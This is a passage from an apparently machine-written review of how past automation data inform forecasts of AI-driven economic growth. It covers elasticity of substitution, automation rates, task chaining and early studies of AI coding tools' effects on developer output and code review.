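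An explosion in this model requires both the cost of running AI and the share of research tasks that only people can do to fall fast enough. Tadepalli expresses each requirement as a return that must exceed one, and his central estimates are 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for the spread to new tasks. Both returns exceed one in 49% of his simulations, though he warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion.

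The elasticity, σ, accounts for only 2% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 45% for the rate at which AI becomes cheaper to run. This is because σ affects only the return on new tasks, which is higher than an explosion requires. Even if σ were zero, that return would be about 1.35.

This result does not settle the argument about experiments, because Tadepalli's model uses compute only to run AI researchers. He says it omits experimental compute, one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. The model also omits AIs with better research judgement than any person, which are prominent in the AI Futures Project's 2025 forecast.

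On his figures, counting experiments as a research input raises the log growth of total input from 0.86 to 1.15 a year, which lowers the efficiency return from 1.07 to roughly 0.80. The return of 0.80 applies if better software also makes experiments cheaper at the same rate, and it is close enough to one that an explosion remains possible within his margin of error. If experiments do not get cheaper and σ between experiments and labour is one, only labour's third of spending counts, and the return drops to about 0.27. The top of his range, 2.52, would drop to about 0.63. With σ below one, the return would keep falling towards zero as AI researchers became more abundant.

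## Whether values from past automation hold for AI

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts who forecast these effects disagree more about what very capable AI would do to the economy than about how fast AI will improve. Values from past automation, such as tractors and computers, could narrow that disagreement, but only if they also hold for AI.

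### The case for transfer

Tasks seem to be complements because of what people produce, not because of the machines they use. Jones illustrates weak links with the 1986 explosion of the space shuttle Challenger, which gave the "O-ring" theory of production its name. Cold weather had made the shuttle's rubber seals brittle. Better engines or computers would not have saved it, and the seals would have mattered just as much if AI had designed the rest of the shuttle.

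Jones sees the same logic in radiology, an early case of AI at work. There are more radiologists now than in 2016, when the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said we should stop training them, and they earn more. Radiologists do more than read scans, so automating most of their tasks can make the rest more valuable. Jones expects the opposite for Uber drivers, because AI can take over their whole job.

This is a good reason to carry over the task elasticity, but a weaker reason to carry over the capital–labour elasticity, which also depends on how readily machines take over tasks. It is no reason to carry over the automation rate, because a hospital does not determine how quickly AI learns the rest of a radiologist's work.

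The second part of the case is that US income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, through electrification, the combustion engine, antibiotics and the internet. In a passage that Conversable Economist quotes, Jones adds that many of these inventions automated parts of research, yet none of them changed the long-run growth rate. AI might be the latest great idea that keeps growth from slowing, a view he considers pessimistic but possible.

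Computing power is the most relevant precedent because it grew about 100-million-fold in fifty years. The absence of explosive growth over that period is strong evidence against a σ well above one, but it can't distinguish 0.3 from one. Suppose computers start with 3% of income, roughly their share today, and keep doing the same tasks. A 100-million-fold increase in computing would then raise output by about 1% at σ = 0.3, by 74% at σ = 1, and more than 3,000-fold at σ = 1.5. Spread over fifty years, 74% is only 1.1% a year, which could easily be part of ordinary 2% growth.

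The remaining argument for borrowing a number from past automation is that, although it may be wrong, other people can check where it came from and argue about the direction of the error. That is harder with a guess like Davidson's.

### Changes far larger than those in the data

Most estimates of σ come from changes of less than twofold in wages or capital per worker, but models of AI growth apply them to inputs that could grow a thousandfold.

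Suppose two groups of tasks each account for half of costs, and σ is 0.7 while the first group doubles. Output rises by 38%. Now let the first group grow to a thousand times its original level. Output reaches 4.5 times its starting level if σ stays at 0.7, 1.7 times if σ drops to 0.3 after the first doubling, and about 19 times if σ rises to one after the first doubling. Data from the first doubling are the same in all three cases.

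Some evidence suggests that σ drifts. Growiec (2021), in *Automation, Partial and Full*, cites his own work with Jakub Mućk, which suggests that the US capital–labour elasticity has been falling since the 1980s. He also cites two studies that found it rising.

Defenders of a constant σ can point to computers, whose share of income fell as they became abundant. This decline makes it more likely that an abundant input remains a complement, but it doesn't show that σ stayed constant.

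This objection applies to σ itself, whose value for AI could be higher or lower than past estimates. It is therefore a reason to use a wider range of values, but not to prefer higher ones.

### Machines that can take over whatever becomes scarce

If a factory runs short of inspectors, a welding robot can't fill in, but a general AI system might be able to, and then the shortage would not last. This objection applies mainly to the automation rate and doesn't affect the task elasticity.

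In Growiec's model, much depends on whether values from past automation hold for AI. A job consists of two complementary parts, and people and machines are substitutes within each part. Machines can do only one part under "partial automation" and both under "full automation".

Suppose a translation agency has 100 people, and every text needs translating and checking. The two tasks are equally important, and the elasticity of substitution between them (σ) is 0.3. People translate and check at the same speed. A machine translates as fast as a person, and in the last column it can also check, but only at a tenth of a person's speed.

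| Machines | Output if machines only translate | Output if machines can also check |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 200 | 125 | 125 |
| 1,000 | 134 | 208 |
| 10,000 | 135 | 1,142 |

With fewer than 100 machines, some people still translate, and an extra machine is worth as much as an extra person, so people and machines are perfect substitutes. Between 100 and 200 machines, all the people check and all the machines translate, and the elasticity of substitution drops to 0.3. Beyond 200, it stays at 0.3 if machines can't check. If they can, translation is by then so abundant that even a slow machine is worth using as a checker, and people and machines become perfect substitutes again.

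An economist with data from the middle range would measure 0.3 in both cases and could not tell which column came next. The elasticity between translating and checking is 0.3 in every row, but the capital–labour elasticity changes once machines can do the second part, even badly, so the forecast goes wrong.

Growiec illustrates the switch with photography. Kodak automated for decades without shrinking and employed nearly 145,300 people at its peak. Instagram, which lets people share pictures with no human help, was founded by a team of fifteen. His other example, Amazon replacing the bookshop chain Borders, is less convincing because people still pack and deliver many of the books.

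Bayesian Investor makes the same argument about the whole economy. Once human labour is no longer a weak link, the elasticity between human and machine work stops mattering, so forecasters should focus on the automation rate and on when general-purpose robots arrive. Bayesian Investor expects robots to match a typical human at general labour around the end of this decade, and thinks this forecast explains nearly all of the disagreement with Jones about growth.

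If people now do 19% of tasks, machines would have to take over about half of the remaining tasks each year for the human share to fall to 1% in four years. That is far faster than past automation. If machines took over 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year, the same fall would take more than 170 years. At the 4% rate in Jones and Tonetti's faster calibration, it would take 72 years.

Bayesian Investor bases this forecast on the rapid growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete, and on the claim that progress on cognitive tasks will carry over to physical ones. Robot software seems to be getting more dexterous, and Bayesian Investor regards the remaining problems as fairly ordinary hardware engineering. But even after AI can do a physical task, automating it across the economy takes time, because someone has to build the robots, and firms have to buy them and rearrange their work.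 A forecast based on capability leaves out these delays, which the historical rate includes.

Growiec's argument also applies to new tasks. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's models, new tasks keep people employed because machines can't do them at first. If general AI can do a new task as soon as someone invents it, that source of human work disappears, and past data on job creation become a poor guide to the future.

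### Research aimed at the bottleneck, and digital workers

In Jones and Tonetti's growth model, a new idea improves machines by the same percentage at every task. Coey objects that companies would aim their research at the bottleneck, and a low σ makes the reward for doing so very large.

Suppose again that two groups of tasks have equal costs, and that machines then improve the first group tenfold. At σ = 0.3, the second group then accounts for 99.5% of costs, so a 1% improvement there raises output about 215 times as much as a further 1% improvement in the first group. At σ = 0.7, the ratio is only 2.7. Researchers therefore stand to gain more from removing a bottleneck when it limits output more severely.

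But inventors have always had this incentive, and the historical automation rate already reflects their results. Some essential work is also hard to improve, as Aghion and colleagues point out. Targeted research justifies assuming a higher automation rate only if AI makes scarce tasks easier to automate, for instance because the system that does the research can also learn them.

Coey's second proposal is to add digital workers to the model as a third input alongside capital and labour. Their number would depend on investment in AI rather than on population growth. Within each task, their output would add to that of people and machines.

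Jones and Tonetti could answer that their model already includes digital workers. They treat a new way of doing an old task as equivalent to a better machine, and a digital worker is a new way of doing many old tasks. That seems right, but a separate term for digital workers would still change the forecast if they could do tasks that ordinary machines can't, which is a question about the automation rate. It would also change the forecast if their number could grow much faster than the stock of machines. That possibility concerns the form of the model, and there is no historical growth rate for digital workers to use in it.

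Coey also questions whether AI will leave the rule for producing ideas unchanged. AI might help scientists find and combine earlier work, which would slow the rate at which new ideas become harder to find. It might also help them choose better experiments, so that extra research spending achieves more.

Small changes of this kind would alter the long-run result. In the continuation scenario, where Φ is 0.95, growth eventually levels off. If a 1% rise in research spending produced 1.1% more new ideas each year instead of 1%, Φ would rise to 1.05 and growth would eventually explode, even with σ still at 0.3. If ideas grew half as fast as output in the long run instead of a third as fast, Φ would be 1.43. Coey has only anecdotal evidence that AI is changing research in this way, and says it is still early. Even so, a modeller who worries only about σ and the automation rate could miss another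 equally important value borrowed from past data.

### Reorganising work around AI

Task models usually let firms decide separately whether to automate each task. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, argue that this leaves out much of the gain from AI. In their model, work is a sequence of steps, and a firm can hand several neighbouring steps to AI as a "chain", so that a person checks only the final result.

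Suppose an analyst has to fetch data, analyse them and draft a report, and each step takes 30 minutes by hand. Making a request to an AI and checking the result takes 25 minutes, however many steps the request covers. If any step goes wrong, the analyst has to repeat the whole request.

| Chance that AI gets a step right | One step with AI, average time | All three steps as a chain, average time |
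|---|---|---|
| 60% | 42 minutes | 116 minutes |
| 70% | 36 minutes | 73 minutes |
| 80% | 31 minutes | 49 minutes |
| 90% | 28 minutes | 34 minutes |

The whole job takes 90 minutes by hand. At 60%, AI saves the analyst no time, so an improvement from 50% to 60% would not have helped. At 80%, AI is still slower than the analyst on any single step, but having it do a chain of steps cuts the time for the job almost in half. A firm that compared people and AI one step at a time would keep doing everything by hand.

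Automation can therefore arrive in jumps, after a period in which better AI seems to have little effect. This makes it risky to extrapolate a smooth automation rate, and it casts doubt on the structure of any model that treats tasks as independent.

The evidence for chains is suggestive. Demirer and colleagues combine a US database of occupational tasks with data on how people use Anthropic's AI models. They find that the steps people give to AI tend to be adjacent, and that the same kind of step is more likely to go to AI in occupations where its neighbours do too. Occupations in which the suitable steps are scattered use AI less. In tutoring, for example, preparation alternates with questions from the student, while a lecturer can prepare everything in one block. However, a language model put the steps of each occupation in order, so errors in that ordering could affect all three results.

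The effect of chains on σ is less clear. Each firm in the model needs every step in fixed proportions, so its σ is zero. But because firms use AI differently, the economy as a whole can still behave like a CES function of manual labour, AI-assisted labour and capital, much as in Houthakker's example of plants that use inputs in fixed proportions. If so, part of the measured elasticity comes from differences between firms, and the elasticity could change as firms reorganise. This weakens the claim that complementarity is a property of production alone.

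A natural reply is that earlier technologies also reorganised work. Jones notes that electricity and computers changed the economy over about fifty years. An automation rate averaged over the years since 1950 reflects both long waits and sudden changes, so it could be accurate over several decades even if it is badly wrong for the next five years.

### Limits that could be tighter than before

AI could also face obstacles that slowed earlier machines less. Conversable Economist mentions organisational and political change, which may lag behind what AI can do. Laws could require humans to make some decisions. Jones argues that weak links may also make AI more dangerous, because someone who damages one link can disable a whole system, for example by hacking banks. Governments worried about this might restrict the most capable AI systems.

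Some customers will want a person to do the work. Jones suggests music, art and sport as examples, and Jones and Tonetti add delicate business negotiations to the work that people will probably keep for decades. Spectators of professional sport pay partly to see human effort, so a better machine is not a substitute for an athlete.

Legal limits and preferences like these reduce the automation rate and can keep automation from reaching 100% of tasks. A forecaster can almost ignore them if automation elsewhere is slow, but not if it is fast. Suppose people do 19% of tasks and will always keep 4%. If machines take over 1.7% of the other human tasks each year, people will do about 10% of all tasks after fifty years, compared with 8% if nothing were off limits. If machines take over 20% a year, people will do 4.2% after twenty years, compared with 0.2% if nothing were off limits.

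Most of these models don't model energy separately. Bayesian Investor expects limits such as energy to replace human labour as the main bottleneck after about 2030. A historical σ between capital and labour would then be the wrong number to use.

Historical values already reflect some of these obstacles. Factories needed permits and power, and customers sometimes preferred handmade goods. These obstacles justify a lower automation rate for AI only to the extent that it faces stricter rules or scarcer resources than earlier machines did.

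### Early evidence from programming

Programmers adopted AI early, and their work leaves detailed records. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier.

The table gives the effects 21 to 30 weeks after adoption for three generations of tools. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types. Interactive agents write code under supervision, and autonomous agents finish whole assignments alone. A commit is a saved set of changes, a pull request is a request for colleagues to accept changes into a project, and a release is a published version of the software.

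| Stage | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | All three combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3 times |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5 times |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | – | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rises by 180% in total, but releases rise by only 30%. These figures are not quite comparable, because autonomous agents can't publish releases themselves and so add only to commits. Without the agents, commits rise by about 145%, still far more than releases.

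Developers may also adopt new tools when they are about to be busy. As a check, the same method applied to Docker, a programming tool without AI, gives a lasting 23% increase in commits. Even if busy periods explain all of that increase, most of the effect of interactive agents remains.

Demirer and colleagues model the pattern with a chain of CES functions in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort. The best fit has a σ of 0.25, close to the values that Jones and Tonetti use. They describe this as suggestive evidence, not as identification of the real production function. Their caution is warranted because the fit uses only the autocomplete results, assumes the same σ at every stage, and holds human effort at the later stages fixed.

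Developers who save time on typing can spend more time reviewing and publishing. That would make releases rise more than they would with fixed effort, so the fitted σ could be too high. It could also be too low, because some of the extra code may not have reached a release within 30 weeks.

The fitted values also imply that unlimited code would raise releases by only about 9% if nothing else changed, but interactive agents raised them by 20%. On this model, the newer tools must have helped with later stages too. Demirer and colleagues interpret their results this way, and conclude that the bottleneck is moving towards the end of the process as AI improves. So the data are consistent with both a low σ and rapid automation of the tasks that hold output back.

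Another bottleneck may lie outside production. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month before 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026, but new apps as a group received no more ratings in their first three months than before. Many of the extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find the good ones.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) shows a bottleneck shifting within months at one mid-sized software firm, where the study followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of accepted pull requests per engineer within a year.

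Pull requests per active developer rose 2.1-fold, from 21 a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. To isolate the effect of AI, the study compares the change in each developer's output after adoption with the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same over those months. Its main estimate is that AI increased output 1.46-fold at April 2026 levels of use. The tools were not randomly assigned, and the size of the effect is uncertain. Two stricter methods give average gains of 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level, compared with 42% from the simplest method.

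The extra code doubled the load on each reviewer. A fixed supply of reviewers would have become the bottleneck, but the firm gave much of the reviewing to AI. The share of pull requests with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share with a human review fell from 89% to 68%. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, though this crude measure of quality would miss problems that take longer to appear.

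Critics of borrowed values have this kind of case in mind, because the technology that created the shortage also relieved it. It happened in unusually favourable conditions, at a firm that did not limit spending on AI tools. Even there, adoption raised output by 44% in newer codebases but by only about 12% in those from before 2022, and the 12% is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

Neither study identifies a long-run σ, which would require observing how the mix of AI and human work responds to a change in relative cost while the technology stays the same. In both studies, the technology improved as people used more of it. At the software firm, monthly spending on one AI tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026, while pull requests per developer rose 1.7-fold. During the study, the firm also got three new generations of AI models and changed how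 it reviewed code. He and colleagues could not separate the effect of better models from that of heavier use, so the steeply diminishing returns that the spending and pull request figures suggest may not reflect heavier use alone.

The studies also don't measure what a growth model needs. Counts of pull requests and releases don't measure the value of the software produced, and the elasticity between writing and reviewing code is weak evidence of whether more software can make up for a shortage of nurses. Study periods of a few months, or even two years, are too short for firms to redesign jobs and train people for the work that remains.

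Random assignment would remove some of these problems, but it is getting harder to arrange. METR (2026) reported in February that a growing number of developers had declined to join its experiment because they did not want to work without AI. METR thinks this probably makes its estimate of the speed-up too low. It also had trouble measuring the working time of developers who ran several AI agents at once.
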